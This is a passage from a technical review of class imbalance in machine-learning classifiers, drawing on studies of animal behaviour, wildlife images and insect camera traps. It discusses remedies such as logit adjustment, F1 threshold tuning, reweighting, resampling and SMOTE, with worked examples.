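In 2021, Arablouei and colleagues argued that classifiers do badly on rare cattle behaviours such as drinking because there are too few examples, and that class imbalance is not the main cause, because several ways of rebalancing the training data brought no meaningful improvement. They had recorded ten steers in 2018 and eight heifers in 2020, and cut the data into non-overlapping five-second windows. They tested their network on one animal at a time after training it on the rest of the herd, and also trained it on one herd and tested it on the other.

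The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients:

| Behaviour | Windows, 2018 herd | Windows, 2020 herd | Tested on 2018, trained on 2018 | Tested on 2018, trained on 2020 | Tested on 2020, trained on 2020 | Tested on 2020, trained on 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grazing | 6,588 | 6,156 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Ruminating or resting | 5,628 | 4,080 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Other | 178 | 222 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
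| Drinking | 104 | 594 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Walking | 65 | 910 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Among the three rare behaviours in the 2018 herd, walking had the fewest windows and the highest score, while "other" had the most windows and the lowest score, so scarcity can't explain how they ranked. The "other" class contained everything that didn't fit elsewhere, so its examples probably have little in common.

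Walking and drinking both had many more examples in the 2020 herd, and both scored higher there. This may only weakly support the argument, because their shares of the data also rose and the Matthews coefficient depends on prevalence. If the network made as many false positives as false negatives for each behaviour in the 2018 herd, and its recall and false positive rate stayed the same, the higher prevalence in the 2020 herd would raise the coefficient from 0.73 to 0.83 for walking and from 0.56 to 0.69 for drinking. The actual scores were 0.85 and 0.72, so the change in prevalence could account for most of the rise.

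Comparing scores on the same test herd removes this problem. When tested on the 2020 herd, a network trained on the 2018 herd scored 0.21 lower for walking, 0.13 lower for drinking and only 0.03 lower for grazing than one trained on the 2020 herd. Some of this loss comes from switching to different cattle. When tested on the 2018 herd, the network trained on the 2020 herd scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower for walking and drinking than the one trained on the 2018 herd, even though its training data had 14 times as many examples of walking and nearly six times as many of drinking. The losses were much larger for the network trained on the 2018 herd, so having few examples probably harmed it too.

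Both datasets have about 12,000 windows, so comparing the two herds can't show whether the low count or the low share in training was responsible. The rebalancing trials are more informative because discarding common examples raises the share of walking but leaves its count at 65. Raising the share this way didn't help.

The claim therefore seems partly right for these cattle, but it doesn't generally explain why rare behaviours score badly. The brown bear classifier recognised running almost perfectly, although on a much easier test, and it had only 148 windows of running, not many more than the 104 windows of drinking in the 2018 herd. In BEBE, data from four times as many animals usually improved a behaviour's score only slightly.

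Arablouei and colleagues' results also show that the signal matters. Drinking produces about as much up-and-down movement overall as ruminating or resting. The team added filters that the network adjusts during training, and the amounts differed clearly after filtering. The new features were particularly helpful for less frequent behaviours such as drinking, even though no examples were added.

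## Evidence from video and images

With image collections, researchers can discard pictures from chosen classes and retrain, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a class's share of the data from the effect of its number of examples. Most image collections label species or objects instead of behaviours, but prevalence, class count and signal strength matter in the same way.

### Experiments that set class sizes on purpose

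*A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2017) created imbalance in three image collections of increasing difficulty: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of objects). In one design, called step imbalance, some classes keep all their images and the rest are cut to the same smaller number. Researchers still use this design. For example, *RPP* (2026), a study of how to detect maliciously altered training images, used common classes up to 200 times as large as the rare ones.

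Buda and colleagues found that imbalance harmed classification. Their main score was the area under the ROC curve, so the arithmetic of F1 can't explain the result. They also concluded that the smaller total number of training images was not enough to explain it. But shrinking a class lowers both its count and its share, as this invented example with five common and five rare classes shows:

| Training set | Images per common class | Images per rare class | Share of each rare class |
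|---|---|---|---|
| Large and balanced | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
| Unbalanced | 5,000 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Small and balanced | 500 | 500 | 10% |

Both count and share change from the first set to the second. From the second to the third, the rare classes keep their count of 500 and only their share changes. Fang and colleagues also kept the count fixed, at five or six images per rare class, and accuracy on those classes fell when only the common classes grew. *Beyond Rebalancing* (2025) shrinks the rare class step by step in artificial two-class data of varying complexity, so count and share again fall together.

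Van Horn and Perona studied how the number of classes affects accuracy in *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017), using photographs of birds. Accuracy was excellent for species with many training pictures and dropped steeply as the number of pictures fell. Adding species did little harm as long as each had enough pictures. Training on common species hardly helped the network recognise rare ones.

Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem in a large field study, *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images*. They trained networks on pictures from Snapshot Serengeti, a project with 225 motion-triggered cameras in Tanzania. Their best single network named the species correctly in 93.8% of the images that experts had checked. But wildebeest, zebra and Thomson's gazelle made up 63% of the capture events (the short bursts of pictures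 a camera takes each time it is triggered). More than 20 of the 48 species together made up about 1%, and accuracy for some of the rarest was close to zero.

Showing the network pictures of rare species more often during training raised its accuracy on rhinoceroses from near zero to about 80%. The photographs were the same, so they must already have contained enough information to recognise most rhinoceroses. But accuracy for a single species is its recall, so the comparison doesn't show how many other animals the network now mislabelled as rhinoceroses.

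The result for the zorilla, a small striped relative of the weasel, is much less certain. Accuracy on zorillas reached 40% with the same method, but the dataset had only 17 capture events with them. The test set contained about 6% of all events with animals, so it would have included about one zorilla event.

### Ten times as many pictures of British wildlife

The 2017 experiments used older networks. In a more recent study, *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) examined what happens when only the amount of training data changes. He started with DeepFaune, an openly available classifier already trained on European wildlife, and trained it further to recognise 28 classes of British mammals and birds. The training data were 42,719 crops, which are pictures cut down to a single animal. He repeated the training on random subsets of different sizes, three times for each size, keeping each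 class's share of the data the same.

He tested the networks on crops set aside from his own archive and on 20,212 photographs from MammalWeb, a separate citizen-science project:

| Share of training crops | Crops | Macro F1, own archive | Macro F1, MammalWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,270 | 0.990 | 0.838 |
| 25% | 10,681 | 0.992 | 0.843 |
| 50% | 21,360 | 0.990 | 0.838 |
| 100% | 42,719 | 0.993 | 0.839 |

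Using ten times as many crops made no detectable difference on MammalWeb. With a newer version of DeepFaune as the starting point, macro F1 rose slightly, from 0.846 with a tenth of the crops to 0.857 with all of them.

These results contrast with those of an earlier study that Fergus cites, in which Schneider and colleagues (2020) trained older networks on Canadian camera-trap pictures. Average recall was 0.97 for classes with more than 1,000 training images but 0.75 for those with fewer than 500. Recall among the small classes had a standard deviation of 0.33, so the networks must have recognised some of them far better than others. Fergus explains the flat curve by arguing that most of the newer network's ability came from its earlier training.

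But the flat curve is little evidence about the rarest species. A tenth of the crops is about 150 per class on average, and some classes would have had fewer. MammalWeb contained only 14 of the species. It lacked the capercaillie, curlew and pine marten, which were among the reasons for building a British classifier.

Two of the 14 species, muntjac and red squirrel, had only three test pictures each, all from one sequence per species. Macro F1 weights every species equally, so these six pictures account for a seventh of its weight. For the released network trained on all the crops, muntjac had an F1 of 0 and red squirrel an F1 of 1. The network labelled all three red squirrels as grey, but the scoring accepted any squirrel label because DeepFaune doesn't distinguish the two species. Without these six pictures, the network's macro F1 would be 0.91 instead of 0.85.

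The muntjac results also show how a common lookalike lowers precision. The network built on the newer version of DeepFaune labelled only 3.8% of the roe deer pictures as muntjac (203 of 5,361). It used the muntjac label 242 times in all, never correctly. Even if it had also recognised all three muntjac, only about 1% of its muntjac labels would have been right.

### Insects with the same number of pictures

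In *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery*, Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues (2026) used nearly a million pictures from 1,801 videos of insects and spiders crawling through camera traps in Germany. They trained a network to assign each picture to groups at up to five levels, from "insect" down to families such as wasps, with 34 classes in total. They gave errors on rare classes more weight during training, and the network assigned only the broader group when its confidence in a narrower one was 0.6 or less.

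The number of training pictures was a poor guide to how well the network recognised a class:

| Class | Training pictures | Source videos, including test | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March flies (Bibionidae) | 3,060 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Sawflies (Symphyta) | 3,076 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Wasps (Vespidae) | 3,323 | 33 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Black scavenger flies (Sepsidae) | 6,026 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
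| Leaf beetles and relatives (Chrysomeloidea) | 10,645 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ants (Formicidae) | 18,000 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

March flies and sawflies had almost the same number of training pictures, but March flies scored more than three times as high. This doesn't show that March flies in general are easy to recognise, because all 3,060 of their training pictures show one fly, filmed over ten minutes, and all 1,155 test pictures show another, filmed six days later for a minute and a half. If we count each insect as one test, the network had one success in one test, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 3% and 100%.

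Leaf beetles and their relatives had more than three times as many training pictures, but these showed only two beetles. The test pictures showed two others. All four looked different from each other, and the network recognised none of the test pictures. More pictures of the first two beetles would probably not have helped.

Sawflies and black scavenger flies had high precision but very low recall. The network found 65 of the 510 test pictures of scavenger flies and wrongly gave that label to only three other pictures. The scavenger flies' low F1 therefore comes from missed pictures rather than false positives, and it would be about as low if they made up half of the test set. The network labelled nearly all the missed pictures as closely related flies or placed them in none of the narrow groups. It may have required too much evidence for the scavenger fly label, or the test insects may have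 looked unlike the few in the training videos. Recall and precision alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Earwigs had the fewest training pictures, 733, and an F1 of 0.24. The network labelled only 46 of their 285 test pictures at the level that separates earwigs from beetles and flies, and all 46 labels were correct. It missed the other 239 because its confidence at that level was below the cut-off, so it withheld the label, though some of the withheld labels might have been wrong.

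Much of the problem with wasps was that they resemble hoverflies, a more common class. The network mistook 9.0% of wasps for hoverflies and only 5.6% of hoverflies for wasps. But the test set had 1,018 pictures of wasps and 6,000 of hoverflies, so the network mislabelled 92 wasps as hoverflies and 334 hoverflies as wasps. These hoverflies made up about three quarters of the pictures that the network wrongly labelled as wasps. If the test set had contained as many hoverflies as wasps, the network's precision for wasps would have been about 0.82 instead of 0.63, and its F1 0.77 instead of 0.67.

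### What a correlation across classes can show

Across all 34 classes, the logarithm of the number of training pictures explained 35% of the variation in F1. Using the total number of pixels instead (the number of pictures times their average size) raised this to 45%. Mahfoud and colleagues conclude that a network can do well on rare classes when training gives them more weight. They report no comparison with an unweighted network, so we can't tell from the correlation how much the weighting helped.

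The classes also overlap, so a picture of a wasp counts towards wasps, three larger groups and insects as a whole. The broadest groups have the most pictures and often score well because it is easier to assign a picture to a broad group. Among the 23 classes without subclasses, the published figures suggest that the number of pictures explains only about 20% of the variation in scores, and the number of source videos explains about the same. With 23 classes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 50%.

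Even a precise correlation would not tell us how much a class would gain from more pictures. Suppose that a class's score depends on both its count m and its signal strength s:

F1 = a + b log₁₀(m) + c s.

Here b is the gain from ten times as many examples, and c is the gain from one more unit of signal strength. If signal strength rises by d on average when we move to a class with ten times as many examples, a plot of F1 against log₁₀(m) has a slope of

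b + c d.

With b = 0.05, c = 0.10 and d = 1, the slope is 0.15, three times the real effect of adding examples (b). If common classes tend to be more varied and harder to recognise, so that d = −0.5, the slope is zero even though more examples would help every class.

In the insect data, the number of pictures in a class and its distinctiveness are probably related, because the team split groups into families where there were enough pictures and the families looked distinct, and left rarer or more uniform groups whole. Picture size is probably related to signal strength too, because small insects show less detail. The total number of pixels combines picture size with the number of pictures, so doubling the size of every picture would double the total without adding any insects.

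Other features of the data could make the correlation too weak. Many of the rare classes have only one or two test insects, so their scores vary a lot by chance. Counting pictures instead of insects also obscures the relationship. Neither a low nor a high correlation would therefore prove whether the number of examples matters much.

A correlation can still help us guess which classes will score badly in a similar dataset. In the insect data, a class with ten times as many pictures as another has an F1 0.28 higher on average. Adding data to the same classes has raised F1 much less in other datasets. In Fergus's main experiment, ten times as many crops raised macro F1 by 0.001. In BEBE, training on four times as many animals raised F1 by a median of 0.053, where a slope of 0.28 would predict 0.17. The datasets and networks differ, but these results are a reason not to treat the slope as the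 gain from collecting more data.

### Attacks and mounting in mice

The same question arises when classifying mouse behaviour. In *MSGL-Transformer*, Sharif and Caragea (2026) trained a network on 70 videos from CalMS21, a public set of videos of mice in pairs, and tested it on 19 others. The network receives the positions of seven points on each mouse over 35 frames, rather than the raw images, and labels the last frame.

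The false positive rates and the last column of this table follow from the published precision, recall and number of test frames:

| Behaviour | Share of training frames | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | F1 at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2.8% | 0.57 | 2.0% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Mounting | 5.6% | 0.88 | 1.9% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Investigation | 28.9% | 0.88 | 10.6% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
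| Other | 62.7% | 0.89 | 3.1% | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The F1 score for attack is 0.35 lower than for "other". If the two classes were equally common, the gap would be 0.21, so about 40% of the 0.35 gap arises because F1 depends on how common a class is. The rest is a real difference in how well the network detects the two classes.

Sharif and Caragea say the classifier probably misses attacks because they are rare and resemble other close contact, especially investigation. Mounting is also rare, with only twice as many training frames as attack, but its recall is 31 points higher at almost the same false positive rate. Mounting also has a higher F1 than investigation, which has five times as many training frames.

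The Gaussian model suggests that the difference in prevalence is too small to explain why the network recognised attacks less well than mounting. The recall and false positive rates correspond to a separation of s ≈ 3.2 for mounting and s ≈ 2.2 for attack. At the separation for mounting, halving the prevalence from 5.6% to 2.8% would lower the best classifier's recall only from 0.78 to 0.70. The network also predicted attack about as often as it occurred (12,116 test frames, against a true count of 12,586), but more than 40% of those predictions were wrong.

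Sharif and Caragea make a different argument for rarity as the cause, based on transitions between behaviours. Frames at a transition were classified correctly only 49% of the time, compared with 92% for frames more than ten frames away. For attack, however, accuracy was only slightly lower near transitions (55%) than far from them (57%). They infer that the main difficulty with attack is too little training data, not unclear boundaries between behaviours. But accuracy would also be low both near and far from transitions if attacks resembled investigation throughout.

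Resemblance therefore seems a better explanation than low prevalence, but having few examples could still contribute. The 14,039 training frames of attack are far from independent, because neighbouring windows share 34 of their 35 frames. Having few separate fights to learn from could also make the network worse at separating attack from other behaviours. Training on equally few bouts of mounting would test this.

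The design of the network also affects the result. With the same training data, removing one or both of the network's two special components lowered the F1 for attack to between 0.52 and 0.56. The full network had the highest F1 for attack but not the highest overall accuracy.

### Rats moving away from each other

Sharif and Caragea also tested their network on nine videos of rats, where moving away from the other rat was the rarest of five behaviours. The F1 for this behaviour was 0.07, 0.14 and 0.19 in three test videos, although the area under the ROC curve was between 0.83 and 0.87 in two of them. They take this as a sign that the network ranks the frames well but that the imbalance causes problems with the decision threshold.

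The threshold explains only part of the low scores. In the Gaussian model, those areas correspond to s between about 1.3 and 1.6. Moving away made up about 5% of the frames with one of the five behaviours. At that prevalence, the threshold with the fewest errors gives an F1 between 0.12 and 0.23, close to what the network achieved. The threshold that maximises F1 would raise this to between 0.33 and 0.40. To do much better, the network would need a clearer signal, because moving away overlaps with following and with being alone.

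Sharif and Caragea excluded two even rarer behaviours from the rat results, pinning (0.6% of the frames) and attacks on the nape (1.0%), because of the severe imbalance.

### A minute and a half of drinking

For drinking in caged mice, a low number of examples is a more likely cause of trouble. In *DeepAction*, Harris, Finn and colleagues (2023) tested a video classifier on 10.5 hours of recordings of single mice in their home cages. Drinking made up 0.26% of the labels, or about 98 seconds. Bouts of behaviours other than resting lasted 88 frames on average. If drinking bouts were about that long, the recordings contained only about 33 of them.

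The team cut the videos into clips, trained the classifier on a random share of them and tested it on the rest. Scores for drinking improved erratically as the training share grew. Scores for the other seven behaviours rose quickly at first, then more slowly once training used 10 to 20% of the data. Eating, which made up 7.5% of the labels, followed much the same pattern as small movements, which made up 24.8%.

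A tenth of the clips would contain about three bouts of drinking, so a few unusual ones could change what the classifier learned. Clips added later might include the first good examples of a particular posture. The test scores are also noisy because the test clips contain few bouts, so some of the jumps in score may come from those clips instead of from learning.

The same thing happened in CRIM13, a larger set of videos of mice in pairs. Scores rose unevenly for eating, circling and drinking, each of which made up about 2% of the labels or less. Circling and drinking each made up about 0.3%, or roughly seven minutes across 237 ten-minute recordings. That is four times as much as the drinking in the home-cage videos, but apparently still too little for steady improvement.

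Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. Two groups of human annotators agreed on only 71.6% of the home-cage labels and 69.7% of the CRIM13 labels. These are averages over all behaviours, so they don't show how reliable the labels for drinking were.

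## What reweighting, resampling, thresholds and pretraining change

A classifier can do badly on a rare behaviour because its boundary is too strict, because training gave the class too little weight, because there were too few examples or because the signal is weak. Each remedy acts on only some of these causes, so its success or failure is evidence about what was wrong, as long as the test measures recall and false positives separately.

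### Shifting the boundary

The cheapest remedy is to keep the trained classifier and demand less evidence for the rare class. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, give a version for neural networks with any number of classes. A network's raw scores z_k are also called logits. Instead of picking the class with the highest score, the adjusted network picks the class with the highest value of

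z_k − τ ln π_k,

where π_k is the class's share of the training data and τ sets the strength of the correction. The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so subtracting it raises the scores of rare classes most.

With τ = 1 the formula removes the effect of prevalence. The probability that a window belongs to class k is proportional to π_k times the probability of seeing such a window when the animal performs behaviour k, so dividing by π_k leaves the second factor. Suppose running makes up 1% of the data and the network gives a window a 10% probability of running. Dividing each probability by its share of the data gives 10 for running (0.10/0.01) and 0.91 for other behaviour (0.90/0.99), so the adjusted network labels the window "running". It does the same for every window whose probability of running is above 1%.

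This rule minimises the balanced error, which is the plain average of the classes' error rates. Missing half of all running then counts as much as missing half of all resting. That is a different goal from making the fewest errors, and precision pays for it. Here is the two-class Gaussian model again, with 10,000 windows, 100 of them running:

| Signal strength (s) | Rule | Lowest probability labelled "running" | Running windows found | False alarms | F1 |
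|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fewest errors | 50% | 80 | 8 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Highest F1 | 43% | 82 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Logit adjustment, τ = 1 | 1% | 98 | 225 | 0.46 |
| 2 | Fewest errors | 50% | 10 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 2 | Highest F1 | 16% | 32 | 67 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Logit adjustment, τ = 1 | 1% | 84 | 1,571 | 0.10 |

With s = 4, full logit adjustment finds 18 more running windows than the rule with the fewest errors, but also produces 217 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the labels are for. The shift adds no information in any of these rows, because it leaves the windows in the same order from least to most likely to be running.

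### The threshold that gives the highest F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the best threshold for F1 is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach, provided its probabilities are calibrated. This rule applies to the rows marked "highest F1". Calibrated means, for example, that about 30% of the windows given a 30% probability of running really are running.

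F1 is twice the number of correctly labelled running windows, divided by the sum of the true running windows and the windows labelled "running". Labelling one more window "running", when it has probability p of being running, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1, so labelling more windows in order of decreasing p raises F1 until p falls to F1/2. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

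If a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximises expected F1 is half the best F1 it can achieve. The threshold is therefore never above 50%, and it is lowest for the classes that the classifier recognises worst. If a classifier has learned nothing about a behaviour and gives every window the same probability, it maximises expected F1 by assigning that behaviour to every window. Lipton and colleagues examined this problem for 26,853 subject labels on medical articles. If the features that predict the rare labels are lost, a classifier with thresholds tuned for macro F1 assigns those labels frequently. A very low tuned threshold is therefore a sign that the classifier has little information about the class.

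The threshold also depends on the rest of the dataset. In one of their examples, a case with a 10% probability gets the label if it is the most likely case in its batch, but not in a large batch where all the other cases have a 50% probability, because the threshold there is about one third. A biologist who tunes the threshold for F1 on one herd and applies it to another may therefore be using the wrong one.

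Tuning the threshold works only if the classifier ranks the windows well. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) shows this on an artificial, highly imbalanced dataset of 100,000 examples, where the best possible F1 was 67.5%. Without tuned thresholds, the best classifier, a support vector machine with unequal error penalties, reached 58.0%. Tuning raised it and another support vector machine to the optimum. Logistic regression reached only 56.5% even with tuning, because the shape of its boundary didn't suit the data. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain its low score, given the size of the dataset.

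### Shifting during training

A network can also include the shift in its training. The loss for a window of class y is then

−ln [ exp(z_y + τ ln π_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k + τ ln π_k) ],

and the trained network uses its scores z_k without any addition. Common classes get a head start during training, so the network has to learn higher scores for the rare ones to overcome it. In Mor and Carmon's model this gives exactly the same classifier as ordinary training followed by a shift. Menon and colleagues expect the same whenever the loss has a single lowest point, but a deep network may settle on a different solution.

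Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, tested how strong the shift should be. The value τ = 1 is right for unlimited data, but it did not give the highest average recall on most of their image collections. One collection has 365 kinds of places, with between 5 and 4,980 training photographs each. "Common" below means more than 100 training photographs and "rare" fewer than 20:

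| Strength (τ) | Test recall, common classes | Test recall, rare classes | Test recall, all classes | Training recall, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 35.5% | 20.4% | 29.6% | 82.7% |
| 1.3 | 34.9% | 24.7% | 30.7% | 85.0% |
| 1.6 | 31.2% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 87.3% |

A stronger shift raises recall on rare classes and lowers it on common ones, while the average hardly changes. The last column shows that the shift can't close the gap between training and testing on rare classes. At every strength, the network recognises more than 80% of the rare training photographs but at most 29% of new ones, so much of what it learned about those classes was specific to a few pictures. Recall on common classes also fell a lot between training and testing, though by less.

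The best setting probably looks slightly better than it is, because Zhu and colleagues appear to have chosen it by its recall on the test photographs. The test set also has 100 photographs of every class, so wrongly assigning a rare label lowers precision only a little. The same shift toward rare labels would lower precision more on field data.

After one correction for class imbalance, shifting the decision boundary further improves accuracy only slightly. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the class shares implied by a trained network's own predictions and corrects for those instead of the shares in the training data. This raised the accuracy of twelve networks that already used various methods for imbalanced data by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Their accuracy remained between 50% and 73%, so most of the remaining errors must have had causes other than a misplaced boundary.

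An older remedy is to shrink the last-layer weight vectors of common classes, on the assumption that they grow longer than those of rare classes. Menon and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained with gradient descent with momentum, but not in those trained with Adam, where the lengths were unrelated to class size or were even greater for rare classes. Rescaling the weights by their length therefore did not help with imbalance under Adam.

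### Why reweighting fades

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each window by a number that is larger for rare classes. The usual choice is inverse frequency:

weight of class k = N / (C m_k),

where N is the number of training windows, C the number of classes and m_k the class count. For the brown bears, each running window would get a weight of 21.8 and each resting window 0.48.

With unlimited data, this weighting leads to the same boundary as logit adjustment with τ = 1. The two methods differ when a network can fit every training window. Once the loss on a running window is practically zero, multiplying it by 21.8 has almost no effect. Menon and colleagues, summarising Byrd and Lipton (2019), write that a solution with zero training loss remains optimal under any weights. Byrd and Lipton found that weights affected deep networks early in training and that the effect then faded.

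A small example shows how. Suppose movement intensity is the only feature, the highest window of other behaviour is at 2 and the lowest running window is at 3. The network scores a window at intensity x as wx + b and calls it running if the score is positive. For windows on the right side of the boundary, the loss is roughly exp(−|wx + b|). If errors on the running window count ω times as much, and we consider only these two windows, the lowest loss puts the boundary at

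2.5 − ln(ω) / (2w).

Training keeps lowering the loss by making w larger. With ω = 99, the boundary is at 2.27 when w = 10, at 2.39 when w = 20 and at 2.48 when w = 100. The boundary ends up halfway between the two windows, as it would without weights.

The scores grow along with w, so a fixed logit adjustment also moves the boundary less and less as training continues. With logit adjustment, though, one can still raise τ after training until the recall on held-out animals is right. Menon and colleagues likewise treat τ as a setting to tune, because networks are often badly calibrated.

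Reweighting keeps more of its effect when something, such as early stopping or a penalty on large network weights, stops the network from fitting every training window. This may be why it helped in the early trials for the BEBE benchmark. In fully grown decision trees, class weights can influence the splits, but a leaf that contains only resting windows will predict "resting" under any weights. The quickest check is recall on the training windows. If it is already close to 100% for the rare class, a heavier class weight has few training errors left to correct.

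### Repeating and discarding examples

Resampling changes the class shares in the training data. Repeating every running window 20 times has the same average effect on the loss as giving it a weight of 20, so the effect fades for the same reason. But resampling can solve some problems that weighting doesn't. If every batch contains some running windows, the direction of their gradient is less noisy. In a balanced random forest, each tree trains on equal numbers of windows from every class, so every tree's training data includes the rare class. Repeating five windows four times can also meet a minimum leaf size of 20, although the leaf still contains only five distinct observations.

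Training mostly on repeated examples exposes the network to less variety, and Zhu and colleagues point out that this can harm the features it learns. One way to avoid this is to train the whole network on the original data and then retrain only the last layer with equal class shares. In the first step, the network learns from the common classes what movements look like, and the second step sets the boundaries between classes.

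Discarding common windows does little harm if the rare class limits accuracy, but it can remove windows that resemble the rare behaviour. In the bear data, the classifier confused running only with walking. The full dataset contains 1,848 walking windows, but a random sample of 148 windows of behaviours other than running would contain only about 21.

Combining two corrections for the same cause can overshoot. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested this on photographs of 100 kinds of objects with an imbalance of 100 to 1:

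| Correction | Accuracy, common classes | Accuracy, rare classes | Accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced resampling | 64.3% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

The same thing happens in the Gaussian model with s = 4 and 1% prevalence. Balanced training data already put the boundary halfway between the classes. Adding a full logit adjustment raises recall from 0.98 to 0.999, but it also raises the false positive rate from 2.3% to 20%.

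### Inventing examples with SMOTE

The synthetic minority oversampling technique, or SMOTE, creates new examples instead of repeating old ones:

1. Pick a window A of the rare class.
2. Find the k windows of the same class with the most similar features. A common choice is k = 5.
3. Pick one of these neighbours, B, at random.
4. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
5. Add a new window with the features A + u(B − A), and repeat until the class is as large as desired.

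If A has an intensity of 2 and a tilt of 10°, B has an intensity of 3 and a tilt of 30°, and u is 0.25, the invented window has an intensity of 2.25 and a tilt of 15°. Inventing windows this way can help when a class forms one compact cluster with gaps between the few known examples. A decision tree that would otherwise draw a tight box around each example may then draw one larger box around them all.

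The invented windows mislead the classifier when the space between two real ones belongs to another behaviour. Suppose a class has three windows with the head turned left and three with it turned right. With k = 5, each window's neighbours are the other five, three of which are on the opposite side. On average, 60% of the invented windows then lie between the two sides, where the head faces forwards as it does in resting. A single mislabelled window has a similar effect, because SMOTE places invented windows between it and the correctly labelled ones.

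SMOTE also can't correct an unrepresentative sample. If the average of ten real running windows is off, 990 synthetic windows made from them will have roughly the same wrong average. If the neighbours are no more alike than any two members of the class, the synthetic windows' standard deviation will be about 82% of the real windows' (the square root of 2/3). If the neighbours come from the same bout, the synthetic windows will be nearly copies of the real ones.

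Any method that balances the training data distorts the predicted probabilities. If running makes up 1% of the field data but half of the training data, the true odds are the predicted odds divided by 99. A predicted probability of 50% then means 1%, and 90% means 8.3%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) found that medical risk models based on logistic regression overestimated risk after balancing, whether the method was SMOTE, repeating examples of the rare class or discarding examples of the common one. None of the three methods raised the area under the ROC curve, and moving the threshold instead gave a similar balance between missed cases and false alarms. Dividing the odds by 99 corrects the probabilities if balancing changed only the class shares, but SMOTE also changes what the rare class looks like.

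Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) compared balancing methods across many datasets in *To SMOTE, or Not to SMOTE?* Balancing helped weak classifiers but didn't improve the predictions of strong ones, such as modern ensembles of decision trees. This fits the idea that SMOTE mainly moves and smooths the decision boundary, since a classifier that already estimates probabilities well needs only a different threshold.

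### Trials on bears, cats and hens

Jeantet and colleagues found that none of the 125 wildlife studies in their review explicitly compared methods for handling class imbalance, though some compared one method with doing nothing. In Aulsebrook and colleagues' (2024) study of mating behaviour, SMOTE generally raised recall but lowered precision, as expected from a shifted decision boundary.

In the polar bear study in the review, classifiers performed best overall when the training data kept the natural proportions of behaviours. Pagano, Rode and colleagues (2017), in *Using tri-axial accelerometers to identify wild polar bear behaviors*, trained random forests on two-second windows from bears on the sea ice, using three versions of the training data. The first contained 70% of the windows of every behaviour, which kept the natural proportions. The second contained 5% of resting, 30% of walking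 and 70% of everything else. The third contained 500 windows of each behaviour and excluded behaviours with fewer. Overall F1 was 5% higher with the first version than with the second and 7% higher than with the third. The advantage was clearest for less frequent behaviours such as swimming, eating and running.

However, the three versions also had different test data, because the team tested each forest on the windows left over from training. In the first version, 30% of the windows for every behaviour were left. In the second, 95% of the resting windows were left but only 30% of those for the rare behaviours, so there were about three times as many resting windows for each rare one. If a behaviour had a precision and recall of 0.80 in the first test and all its false positives came from resting, the extra resting windows alone would lower its F1 from 0.80 to 0.66. The balanced forests may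 therefore have been as good as the others, or better.

Leaving out the data from the collars' salt-water sensor had a much larger effect. With it, precision and recall for swimming were both above 0.75. Without it, recall fell to 0.29, and the forest labelled much of the swimming as resting, although the number of training windows was the same.

The cat trial points the other way. Dunford, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying animal behaviours from accelerometers*, filmed nine indoor cats wearing collars and trained random forests to recognise seven behaviours. They compared the full data with "standardised durations", which kept at most 60 seconds of each behaviour. They did this with two sets of features, and with either 40 readings per second or averages over one second:

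| Data | Average F1, all data | Average F1, standardised durations |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per second, basic features | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 40 per second, more features | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1 per second, basic features | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 1 per second, more features | 0.60 | 0.74 |

In the first row, the whole gain comes from trotting, whose F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.85. Excluding trotting, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.93 because resting and walking got worse. The make-up of the test data can't explain the rise in trotting's recall from 0.47 to 0.88. But the team apparently split the data into training and test sets after limiting the durations, so the test data were more balanced too, which may explain part of the rise in trotting's precision from 0.54 to 0.83. In the third row, 60 seconds means only 60 examples per behaviour, about 36 of them used for training, and the average F1 fell.

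The high scores at 40 readings per second are also partly due to leakage, because a random split puts readings from the same fraction of a second into both the training and test sets. When Dunford and colleagues applied the best forest, which had an F1 of 0.96, to five free-ranging cats, it found almost no feeding or grooming. An observer who examined the same recordings with a hand-made decision tree estimated about 40 minutes of grooming a day. The two forests that agreed best with the observer on behaviours other than resting had both trained on standardised durations, which gives some support to balancing. But the observer's method was right only 83% of the time on the filmed cats.

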